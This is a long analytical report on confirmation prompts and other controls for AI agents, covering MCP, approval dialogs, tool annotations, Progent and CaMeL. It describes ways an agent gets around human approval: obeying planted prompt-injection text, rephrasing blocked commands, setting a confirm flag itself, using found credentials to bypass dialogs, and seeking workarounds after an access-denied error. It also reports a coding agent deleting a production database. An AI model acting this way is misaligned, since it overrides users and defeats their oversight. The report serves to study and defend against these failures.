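# Human confirmation in a chat interface as a safety control for AI agents

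## How an agent's action reaches a server, and where a person can be asked

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as deleting files, sending messages or spending money, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. Many agents stop before some of these actions and show the user a confirmation prompt, a request to approve or refuse the next step. Confirmation prompts are a form of human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, step into or override what an automated system does. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Oversight of agents falls mostly to the user, who has to check that the software does no damage while trying to get work done.

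A prompt can protect that person only if it is on the route between the model's choice of an action and the action's effect. A small example shows this route.

### From request to deletion

Suppose a user asks a chat application to clear out some old test data. The application is the client: the program the user sees, whether a chat app or a coding tool. It sends the request to the model together with a list of tools, the operations the model may ask for, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model asks for a list of storage volumes, gets one back, and picks out volume 17 as old test data. It then produces a tool call, a structured request to run one operation with named arguments. In the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which AI applications discover and call tools offered by servers, the core of the call would look like this:

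```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_volume",
    "arguments": { "volume_id": 17 }
  }
}
```

Nothing has happened to the volume yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a model cannot run an operation itself; it only emits a request, which other code then carries out. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same arrangement, in which the developer's application executes the code.

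The client now passes the call to the server, which carries out the action. Here the server is the cloud host that stores the volume. It checks that the call is well formed and that the credentials sent with it permit deletion. Then it deletes volume 17 and returns a result, which the client passes to the model, and the model writes that the test data is gone. If volume 17 also held the only copy of some customer records, no one has had a chance to notice.

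### Four places to ask

The easiest place to put a question is in the model's instructions. The user, or the developer who set up the agent, writes "ask me first before deleting anything", and the question and the user's yes are then both ordinary chat text. If the model emits the call without asking, nothing else stops the volume from being deleted without approval. The model may misread the instruction, lose track of it in a long session, or treat an earlier yes as covering this deletion too. Prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, email or file that the agent mistakes for instructions, may also cause the model to skip the question. For example, someone might plant a label on volume 17 stating that the owner has already approved the cleanup. Anthropic explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't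 change what the surrounding program allows.

The second place where a person can be asked is that surrounding program, the client, which can hold back a tool call and open its own dialog. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) reproduces code from two chat applications that differ on this point. ChatMCP's client opens a dialog that the user cannot dismiss without choosing, and it sends the tool call only after the user approves. NextChat's client writes the request to a log and sends it without asking. Persuasive text in an email cannot get the model past ChatMCP's dialog, because ordinary code opens it every time.

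More has to fail here, but the confirmation step can fail in more ways than are obvious. The user may click yes without reading, which becomes more likely as prompts accumulate (approval fatigue), or may have turned the question off earlier. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command offers yes, no, and a yes that also stops it from asking about similar commands. Some prompts also offer a switch to a mode in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Another mode skips permission prompts entirely, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated environments where the agent can do no harm.

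The action can also reach the server without the dialog opening. A Claude Code rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing, and Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program it names. Similarly, a dialog tied to the `delete_volume` tool does not open if the agent finds an access key in a configuration file and uses the command line to tell the cloud host to delete volume 17, or if a colleague connects a different client to the same account.

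A third option is for the server, here the cloud host, to refuse to delete anything until some condition is met. The condition need not involve a person; for example, the server can block the deletion because the credential is read-only. If the server does need a person's answer, it can use MCP's elicitation feature, in which the server returns a question and the client relays it to the user. With a check on the server, volume 17 can be deleted without the user's approval only if the check is faulty, one of the server's routes lacks it, or something other than the user can satisfy the condition.

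This last failure is easy to build by accident. Some servers require an extra argument, `confirm=true`, before they delete anything, but the model fills in the arguments. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents against a test server of this design. In 135 of 160 runs, one low-cost model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, set the flag on its first call to delete a note, before the server had requested confirmation and without consulting the user. The user had asked for the deletion, so no harm resulted, but the flag recorded a confirmation that no person had given.

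Finally, the approval can take place outside the chat. The server keeps the deletion pending and sends the user to an approval page or a phone app, and the answer returns to the server without passing through the model or the client. An unwanted deletion then goes through only if the user mistakenly approves it or the agent controls the page or app used for approval. For example, an agent that operates the user's logged-in browser can press the button on an approval page as it can on any other page.

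### Advisory, client-enforced and server-enforced checks

The four places are better compared by which component will stop the action if the person never answers than by how far they lie from the model. The `confirm=true` flag, for example, sits at the server but still lets the model approve its own action.

An action can complete without an advisory check because nothing on its path depends on the answer. The instruction "Ask me first" is advisory, however emphatically the user phrases it. A flag that the model can set is also advisory as a check on human approval. A client-enforced check, such as ChatMCP's dialog, is part of the client's code. It restricts the model inside that client but doesn't restrict other routes to the server. With a server-enforced check, the service itself refuses the action by every route unless the condition is met. An approval page is server-enforced if the server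 waits for the approval. If only the client waits, the page is client-enforced, even though it looks more impressive.

A fully server-enforced check has to cover every route to the action, which is harder with MCP. Majeed and colleagues explain that an MCP server wraps an external service, often as a small program that turns tool calls into the cloud host's own commands. A check in the wrapper does little to stop an agent that also holds a key to the cloud host, because the agent can bypass the wrapper. The check is fully server-enforced only if the cloud host makes it or the wrapper is the only way in.

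### What MCP asks for

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024, and it has since become the usual way to connect models to outside tools. Its main software libraries were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month when the current version of the specification was announced on July 28, 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification's wording on human approval therefore reaches many products.

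The specification divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application, and a client is the connector inside it that talks to exactly one server. People also often call the whole application a client, as in "client-enforced". Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorization decisions. The full conversation history stays with the host, and servers should not be able to read all of it.

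That last rule is a sensible privacy protection, but it also prevents the server from seeing the user give approval. The central point of Yao and colleagues' analysis is that a server cannot tell whether the host prompted anyone. The request to delete volume 17 includes the protocol version and some details about the client, but the deletion instruction is the same whether the user studied a dialog for a minute or never saw one.

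*Tools*, the part of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 version that covers tool calls, says that for safety and security a human "SHOULD" always be present "with the ability to deny tool invocations". Applications SHOULD also present confirmation prompts, and clients SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. But "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

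The capitalized words follow a convention that Bradner (1997) set out for internet standards in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may have valid reasons to set aside in particular circumstances, after understanding and weighing the full implications. So an application that deletes volume 17 without asking anyone can still conform to MCP, provided its developers had a valid reason and weighed the implications. The same page uses MUST for servers, which have to validate inputs and implement proper access controls. Those controls determine whether this account may delete volumes, but not whether the user wanted this volume deleted.

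The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Specification* also contains a stricter-sounding sentence, which says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". A draft of the next version keeps it. But this "must" is in lower case, so it lacks the formal meaning that the specification gives the word only in capitals. Both texts also state that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

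MUST might have been justified here, since Bradner reserves the word for cases where systems need it to work together or where it limits potentially harmful behavior, and deleting the wrong volume seems to qualify. But he also warns against using it to impose a particular method on implementers, and some agents run overnight with nobody there to ask. The stronger word might not change much anyway. It would change which applications count as conforming, but the server would still receive the same message from conforming and nonconforming applications and be unable to distinguish them.

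Majeed and colleagues used a language model to classify the code of 1,723 MCP applications on GitHub, and found that 37.2 percent had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. In the rest, the model can run any enabled tool just by requesting it. The figure counts every application whose code contains an approval step, whether or not it is on by default, so the share that asks a new user by default could well be lower.

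### When an approval counts as meaningful

Even a prompt that blocks the action may be worthless if the person answering it does not know what volume 17 is. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a usable standard for the person's part. They treat "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as the same thing and take its main purpose to be reducing risk. They define a person's oversight as effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

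Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. With a confirmation prompt, this depends on whether the action waits for the answer and whether a no stops it. Sterz and colleagues exclude pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which the person's actions by default have no effect. An advisory prompt is close to a pseudo-option because a no takes effect only if the model happens to follow it. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, so a user who can save volume 17 only by abandoning the whole cleanup still has causal power.

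Epistemic access requires a person to have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", which is more than access to relevant information, as the term is often explained. Here, the user must know what the action will do and what a refusal would do. A dialog that reads `delete_volume`, 17 is accurate, but the user may learn nothing from it. The user needs only enough knowledge to spot the risk and know how to avert it, which in this case means knowing that the volume holds customer records and has no backup.

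A person has self-control if they can settle on any of the available courses of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Similarly, a user may be unable to give real attention to the fortieth confirmation prompt of the afternoon.

Having fitting intentions means that the person actually wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. A user may want to catch a bad deletion, or may only want to dismiss the dialog. The paper's example of conflicting roles is a hiring manager who must both pick the strongest candidates and guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. Agent users are constantly in a similar position because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, they have to pursue their own goal and supervise the system at the same time.

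Moving a check from the chat to the server strengthens only the first of these conditions. The other three depend on the person and on what the prompt shows them. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the thresholds open because effectiveness comes in degrees and how much is enough depends on the setting. A glance may be enough for a volume with a fresh backup but far too little for one without. This makes it hard to say precisely when someone has failed to meet the standard, which is also based on conceptual argument rather than measurements of people at work.

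Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By that standard, a user who clicked yes with no way of knowing what volume 17 held is not responsible for the lost records, even though the log contains an approval in their name.

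## The case for asking the user before consequential actions

Companies that build agents rely heavily on user confirmation. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* presented an agent that used a web browser on someone's behalf and was trained so that "the person using it is always in control". Defenders of this approach argue that the user knows things no one else involved knows, and that asking is a minor burden compared with a mistake nobody can undo. Their argument doesn't assume that people read dialogs carefully. They want the agent to ask only before consequential actions, meaning those that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something.

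### How OpenAI and Amazon ask

Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks, such as shopping and managing email. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have undone within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrongly dated reminder to take medication, and the wrong item in a food order.

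OpenAI responded with three tiers of safeguards for Operator. The agent was to ask for confirmation before it finalized a purchase, sent an email or otherwise changed the state of the world. On sites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user went idle or left the page. Operator was also to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions and stock trades. In tests on 607 tasks, it asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases that required it.

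Watch mode was the only check that the client enforced. The confirmations depended on the model's training, so if the model failed to ask, the purchase went through. Watch mode worked regardless of what the model did, but it could establish only that someone was at the page, not that they were reading it.

OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, then withdrew that too, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser in ChatGPT Work asks in the chat before it confirms a booking, makes a payment or does anything else that could be hard to reverse. The guide doesn't mention watch mode. A task can continue after the user has closed the computer, and it pauses when it needs an answer. Unattended work with occasional questions seems to have replaced the supervised middle tier.

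For connected apps, such as a mail account, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that run from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". Intermediate settings let the agent read without asking, or take low-risk actions without asking. An approval card describes the app and the proposed action, and the user can decline the action, allow it once or, in some cases, allow all such actions from then on. ChatGPT may also deny a sensitive action outright, without showing a card.

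In the browser, the model still decides when to ask the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the rules for asking are now in a written confirmation policy, which the model receives as an instruction. OpenAI or a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's flagship model, scored 98 percent on confirming financial transactions and 93 percent on confirmations in general.

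Amazon's cloud business, AWS, instead lets the developer decide which actions need confirmation. *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes two patterns for AWS's agent-building service, using the example of an assistant that books employees' time off. In the first, user confirmation, the developer marks the functions that need approval. The assistant can look up a leave balance without asking, but before it books or cancels leave, the application shows the employee the details with Confirm and Reject buttons. In the second, return of control, the agent only prepares the request. The application shows it to the employee in an editable form, then carries out the action itself. An employee who sees that the leave starts on a Sunday can correct the date, whereas with a yes-or-no prompt they would have to reject the request and explain again.

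### What only the user knows

The time-off example also provides the best argument for asking. Suppose an employee mentions three days off in April, and the assistant books them. AWS points out that the employee may only have wanted to know whether the days were available, or may have mistyped the date. The personnel database can't detect either mistake, because it still receives a valid request from someone with enough leave.

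A server can reject requests that break its rules. If the employee changes the form to request 100 days off with a balance of five, AWS leaves it to the application's own interface to reject the request. But a request for three days off in the wrong week breaks no rule, and more engineering on the server can't catch the mistake, because only the employee knows which week is right. This reason for asking would hold even with a flawless server, while the other arguments depend on how well the model or the prompt works.

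This argument is limited because people know their goals better than the means of achieving them. The user who wanted old test data cleared certainly wants to keep the customer records, but may not know that they are stored on volume 17. A prompt makes use of the user's knowledge only if it describes the action in terms the user can judge. That would be easy for three of Operator's five serious errors, since people know who their email is for, when they take their medication and what they want for dinner. The bulk label removals are harder, because the user might have to check a long list of messages to spot the mistake.

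### A second judgment before the damage

A person can also catch an error because they didn't make it. Operator worked from screenshots and often misread long strings of characters. If the same model checks its own work, it may well misread them again, while a person reads the screen independently. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists confirmations among its defenses against prompt injection as well as mistakes. Text planted on a web page may redirect the agent, but the user hasn't been following those instructions and may question a password reset during a restaurant search.

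The user's judgment is less independent of the agent's when the agent writes the confirmation question. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator reports that it has selected all the emails under the label "GitHub Notifications" and asks whether to delete them. If it had selected the wrong emails, its question would repeat the error, and only the screenshot could reveal it. Bedrock's user confirmation passes the application the function and the values the agent wants to use, so the developer can show the user the actual request instead of the model's description of it. The user then judges what will actually run, although a wrong email address can look plausible in either form.

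### What a pause costs

Asking is worthwhile when *p* × *c* × *L* is greater than *t*, where *p* is the probability that the action is a mistake, *c* is the chance that the user catches it, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, and *t* is the burden of answering. Suppose each task needs one answer, which takes ten seconds. At Operator's original rate of five serious errors per 100 tasks, the user spends about 17 minutes answering and gets five chances to prevent a serious error. That is worthwhile even if they miss most of them. If a better model makes one serious error per 1,000 tasks, the user spends nearly three hours answering for each error. That is still little time to protect a company's only copy of its customer records, but far too much to prevent a misplaced email label, so it is better to ask selectively. *c* also tends to fall as prompts pile up, so unnecessary questions make the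 necessary ones less effective.

OpenAI credits confirmations with reducing the risk from Operator's mistakes by approximately 90 percent. But the 92 percent figure measures how often the model asked, and asking prevents an error only if the user answers correctly. If the 90 percent is the share of harmful errors averted, and Operator asked equally often when it was making one, users would have had to catch about 98 percent of the errors it asked them about. It is safer to read the 90 percent as the benefit with a nearly perfect reviewer.

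Newer results show more clearly what asking the user adds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares four models with and without the confirmation policy, on workplace tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files or accounts. Every task could be completed safely. The table gives the percentage of bad outcomes, both overall and for unauthorized transactions alone.

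| Model | All, no policy | All, with policy | Transactions, no policy | Transactions, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7 | 7.2 | 33.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5 | 5.7 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

For the three older models, the policy more than halved the overall rate, and it helped most with purchases, where the moment to ask is fairly obvious. For Astra it made little difference overall, and the rate of data leaks was slightly higher with the policy (4.5 percent) than without it (4.3 percent). Astra may already avoid most of the mistakes that a reminder to ask would prevent, and the rest may be cases where it doesn't recognize a reason to ask. If so, the argument that asking is worth the small interruption is weakening as models improve, at least where the model itself has to decide when to pause.

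A pause can also last hours. If ChatGPT Work stops at midnight to confirm a booking and the user answers at eight, the agent loses a night of work and the booking may no longer be available.

### Honest mistakes

A confirmation check enforced by the client can stop an agent that has misunderstood the request, even though it leaves other routes to the server open. Such an agent has no reason to look for those routes, so it calls the ordinary tool, the dialog opens, and the user says no. The open routes matter a great deal if an agent is looking for them, but if most failures are misunderstandings, the check still prevents most of the harm.

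There is decent evidence that agents go wrong through slips and misjudgments. Operator's 13 errors were all slips in ordinary tasks. When OpenAI simulated how Astra would behave in its employees' coding work, it traced misaligned behavior mainly to overeagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively. In those cases the agent has misjudged what it may do, and asking the user is a natural remedy.

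Overeagerness can also undermine confirmation, because an agent intent on finishing may treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around. In a separate test, OpenAI started models at the point where they had just met a barrier, such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64 percent of runs, and Astra in 19 percent. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and a user's explicit no is a clearer signal than an error message, so the rates may overstate how often an agent would work around a refused prompt. Still, an agent that starts with an honest mistake can end up bypassing the user's decision through routes that a client-enforced check leaves open.

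### What the EU's AI Act requires

Supporters of confirmation prompts can also cite Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also supply the system in a form that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on automated output. This requirement is modest, because a person can know about the tendency and still give in to it.

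Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action. A confirmation prompt is one way to let a person intervene, and a monitoring screen with a stop button could be another.

The article covers only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would normally belong to the first group. An agent that organizes its owner's cloud storage would usually belong to neither, even if it can delete large amounts of data.

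Article 14 also does not apply yet, even to high-risk systems. The European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on July 24, 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, calls the new timetable for high-risk systems the most important change in practice. Article 14 will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027 and to Annex I systems from August 2, 2028. As of late 2026, it shows what lawmakers expect of oversight, but no provider has to comply with it.

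### Whether an approval transfers responsibility

The last argument is that a recorded approval settles who is responsible for an action. AWS lists compliance among the benefits of return of control, since regulated industries may need a person to sign off on an action. If an employee edits a leave request, picks the dates and presses submit, it would be strange to hold the software responsible rather than the employee.

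That example works because the employee could assess everything on the form. The user who approved the deletion of volume 17 could not assess what they were approving, so by Sterz and colleagues' standard they aren't responsible for the lost records. Others may still blame them because the log shows their approval, but the responsibility stays with whoever could have known better, perhaps the developer who designed the prompt or the company that gave the agent access to live data.

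Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a broader form of this criticism. It surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are unable to do the oversight the policies assign them. As a result, it argues, the policies create a false sense of security, lend legitimacy to faulty tools, and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm those tools cause. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works before the public reviews the decision. Mitchell and colleagues find a similar gap in governance frameworks for agents, which set out what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether they realistically can at each decision.

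Defenders of confirmation prompts can fairly reply that Green writes about officials who use an algorithm's output to make decisions about other people, often with no better information than the algorithm had. Someone approving their own email or purchase is in a stronger position because they know what they meant. Removing the prompt also wouldn't produce the institutional review that Green wants; the agent would just go ahead. This reply works for actions whose whole point is to carry out the user's wishes. It is much weaker for technical actions whose consequences the user can't see, and for those, Green's demand for evidence seems right.

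Article 14 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a user who clicks to approve an action takes on all responsibility for it. The duty concerns how the system is designed, so a provider can't meet it by collecting approvals through a prompt that leaves people unable to judge the action.

A record of approval is still useful because it can show who answered, when, and what they were shown, provided the application saves the full text of the prompt with the answer. An investigator could then check whether the user could have noticed the problem. If the log contains only the word "approved", the investigator can't tell, and the user becomes the easiest person to blame.

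## The case that only checks outside the conversation count

Security engineers usually trust the program making a request less than defenders of confirmation prompts do. They assume it is faulty or under an attacker's control and ask which part of the system would still stop it. A language model that has just read a planted instruction fits that assumption well. On this view, a check counts as a safety control only if it works regardless of what the model writes or what anyone writes to it, so it has to be outside the conversation.

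### The reference monitor

The idea is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including some who would write their own programs for it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported that the systems then on sale gave limited protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate attacks. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do.

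Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does this checking. It must always be invoked, even when the operating system makes the request. It must be tamper-proof. And it must be small enough for people to analyze and test, "exhaustively if necessary", to be sure it is correct.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out similar design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under complete mediation, the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Under least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an error. They also recommended fail-safe defaults, so that the system refuses any request that isn't explicitly permitted.

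### How a chat prompt does on these tests

The instruction "ask me first before deleting anything" fails all three of Anderson's conditions. The model decides whether to invoke the check. Someone can tamper with the check by planting text, such as a false note of approval on volume 17. Verifying the check would mean verifying the model itself, which nobody can test exhaustively.

A confirmation dialog in the client is a stronger check than a confirmation in the chat, because ordinary code opens it and that code may be short enough to inspect. But the dialog covers only calls that go through that client. It is tamper-proof only if the agent cannot change the client, which is doubtful for a coding agent that can edit the client's settings files. The mechanism is also hard to verify because it includes a person. An engineer can verify that the program waits for a click, but not that the person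 will make the right choice.

Complete mediation is also an argument against the "always allow" button, which saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Saltzer and Schroeder advised skepticism toward any scheme that does this. A prompt also doesn't enforce least privilege, because the agent holds a credential that can delete every volume in the account both before and after the user answers.

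Saltzer and Schroeder also answered the argument from honest mistakes. They observed that unprotected systems often contain features that prevent mistakes, sometimes so many that any remaining breach is probably deliberate, but they thought it wrong to claim that such systems "provide any security". By this standard, a dialog that stops a confused agent is useful but isn't security. The distinction is partly a matter of definition and makes little difference to a user whose customer records survived, but it starts to matter once an agent is looking for a way around the dialog.

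Their principles do leave room for a person. Separation of privilege requires two keys, held separately, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The user's approval can be the second key, as long as the agent can't also supply it. A `confirm=true` flag that the model fills in fails this condition because the model then controls both keys.

### Tool annotations

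MCP's tool annotations, which are labels that a server attaches to its tools, seem as if they might help. Since March 2025 they have included four true-or-false hints about what a tool does. A March 2026 blog post from Model Context Protocol explains what the hints mean and how a client might use them.

| Hint | What "true" means | Assumed if missing | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
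| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy things, not only add them | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True | Treat its output with suspicion |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. If the cloud host's server gives `delete_volume` no annotations, a client should assume the tool can change and destroy things. A client that follows the hints would then open a dialog before the deletion but let the agent list the volumes without one.

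The weakness is that the server writes its own labels, so it can declare a tool read-only "and delete your files anyway", as the post puts it. If the server marked `delete_volume` as read-only, a client that relied on the label would send the deletion without a prompt. Labels can also be wrong through neglect. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), which compares what tools do with their written descriptions, notes that the two can diverge through ordinary documentation drift. A label that no one updates could become outdated in the same way.

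The specification therefore tells clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original discussion how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". The specification leaves each client to decide how much weight to give the annotations. According to the post, most clients treat any installed server as trusted, so a user who installs a server also accepts its annotations, probably without noticing.

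Many tools have no labels. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, sampled 2,766 tools from the official list of MCP servers and found that 58.8 percent had no annotations. Each server labeled either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels of 98,291 tools on remote servers. About two-thirds set `destructiveHint`, but that hint is meaningful only when the tool isn't read-only, so only 12.9 percent had a usable classification. 3.1 percent were marked as destructive. They also point out that no hint covers whether an action can be undone, which a user deciding about volume 17 would most want to know.

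Clients make little use of the destructive label. The MCP post calls confirmation prompts the most common use of annotations, but Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits and found that marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of them. Some of those 39 prompted with or without the label, and the rest ignored it. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, was the one that used annotations to decide whether to prompt. The read-only label has more effect in some clients. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, skips its prompt for tools with that label, so a tool falsely labeled read-only would run without giving the user a chance to refuse.

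Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if every client followed the cautious defaults and prompted for any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive. They paired destructive tools from their sample with 25 applications. In 5.4 percent of the pairs, the action would still run without approval because the tool's own annotation labeled it as safe. Users would also be prompted much more often about tools that had looked destructive but were not, in 82.6 percent of pairs, up from 32.5 percent.

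### A hint or a contract

The MCP post proposes judging any new annotation by whether it is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. A contract must be true for the system to be safe, and the maintainers want contracts enforced elsewhere, in the authorization layer or the program that runs the tools. They advise client developers to use annotations for the user's convenience but to "keep your actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls", meaning ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same request every time. For example, the post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

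The same distinction applies to the wording of a prompt and the model's account of its own action. These can help a person decide, but the safety of the customer records should not depend on them.

### Narrower access

The simplest deterministic control is a credential with fewer permissions. An agent that only needs to report on storage can use a read-only key, and then no instruction, planted or genuine, can make it delete volume 17 with that key. If the agent has to delete test data, the owner can keep that data in a separate account and give the agent a key that works only there.

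A sandbox limits what an agent's programs can reach on a computer, and network limits restrict where they can send data. Both work only as well as they are configured. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a production database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the incident to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. A well-configured boundary can also leave an opening on purpose. If a sandbox permits email, for example, a planted instruction can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible message (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

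The MCP post describes what the developer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta, a useful way to find such openings. An agent is exposed to data theft when it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of the three stops the attack. But people want all three from an assistant. An agent acting as a secretary, for example, needs to both read and send email. The paper discussed in Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, and presents the added security as worth that loss.

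### One rule in Progent

Rule-based policy tries to lower that price by permitting an action only in the form that the task requires. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that sits between an agent and its tools and compares every tool call with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, says whether to allow or forbid it, and gives conditions on the arguments. In slightly simplified notation, one of the rules in their main example is:

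```
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }
```

The user in this example, "alice" on the messaging service Slack, has asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. In the list, the agent finds a request to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack. A language model then proposes new rules that let the agent read the emails, look up the user's Slack name and send messages. Once the agent has found the name, the model tightens the rule for sending messages into the one above.

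One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, and the agent tries to follow it by calling `send_email`. No rule allows that tool, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error explaining why. The agent then posts the summary to Slack, which the rule permits because the recipient is "alice". If the planted text had told the agent to send the inbox to someone else on Slack, the condition on the recipient would have blocked that too.

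The obvious weak point is that a language model writes the rules, and planted text can fool that model too. Progent deals with this by treating new permissions differently from new restrictions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a proposed policy *P*′ automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions mechanically, does the comparison. Limiting Slack messages to "alice" passes, so Progent applies it at once. Adding `send_email` doesn't pass, and Progent sends it for approval. The owner can have the system deny all such expansions, accept them all, or put each one to a person.

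Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of everyday agent tasks with planted instructions, using an agent built on the older model GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded in 39.9 percent of cases without a defense and in 1.0 percent with Progent, even though Progent accepted every expansion in this test. Without any later updates, the first policy cut the success rate to 2.5 percent, presumably because the model wrote it before anyone could mislead it. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so reviewing them took far fewer decisions than approving every action would.

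Progent, the system with the best result in this camp, still asks a person to approve what the agent may do from now on. Someone who carelessly approves an expansion of those permissions allows more than someone who carelessly approves one bad email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when they write them by hand.

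Progent also has to meet Anderson's first condition. One version relays calls between an existing agent and its MCP servers, so calls to the agent's built-in tools bypass it. Another version, which the developer builds into the agent's program, can cover those calls. Neither covers other clients connected to the same account, so Progent is a strict client-enforced check.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

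A rule about recipients doesn't help if an attacker can change who the recipient is. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, addresses this by tracking where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan for it as a short program. A second, quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

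Suppose the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at three, and Bob's address is in a chat channel. The plan has three steps, which are to read the channel, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the message. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the planning model never reads the post. The attacker may still trick the quarantined model into returning a false address. But the interpreter tags the address with its source, and before sending the message it runs a policy check that can reject a recipient taken from untrusted text. The interpreter can also ask the user to confirm, as TechSpot reported, so this design doesn't eliminate confirmation prompts.

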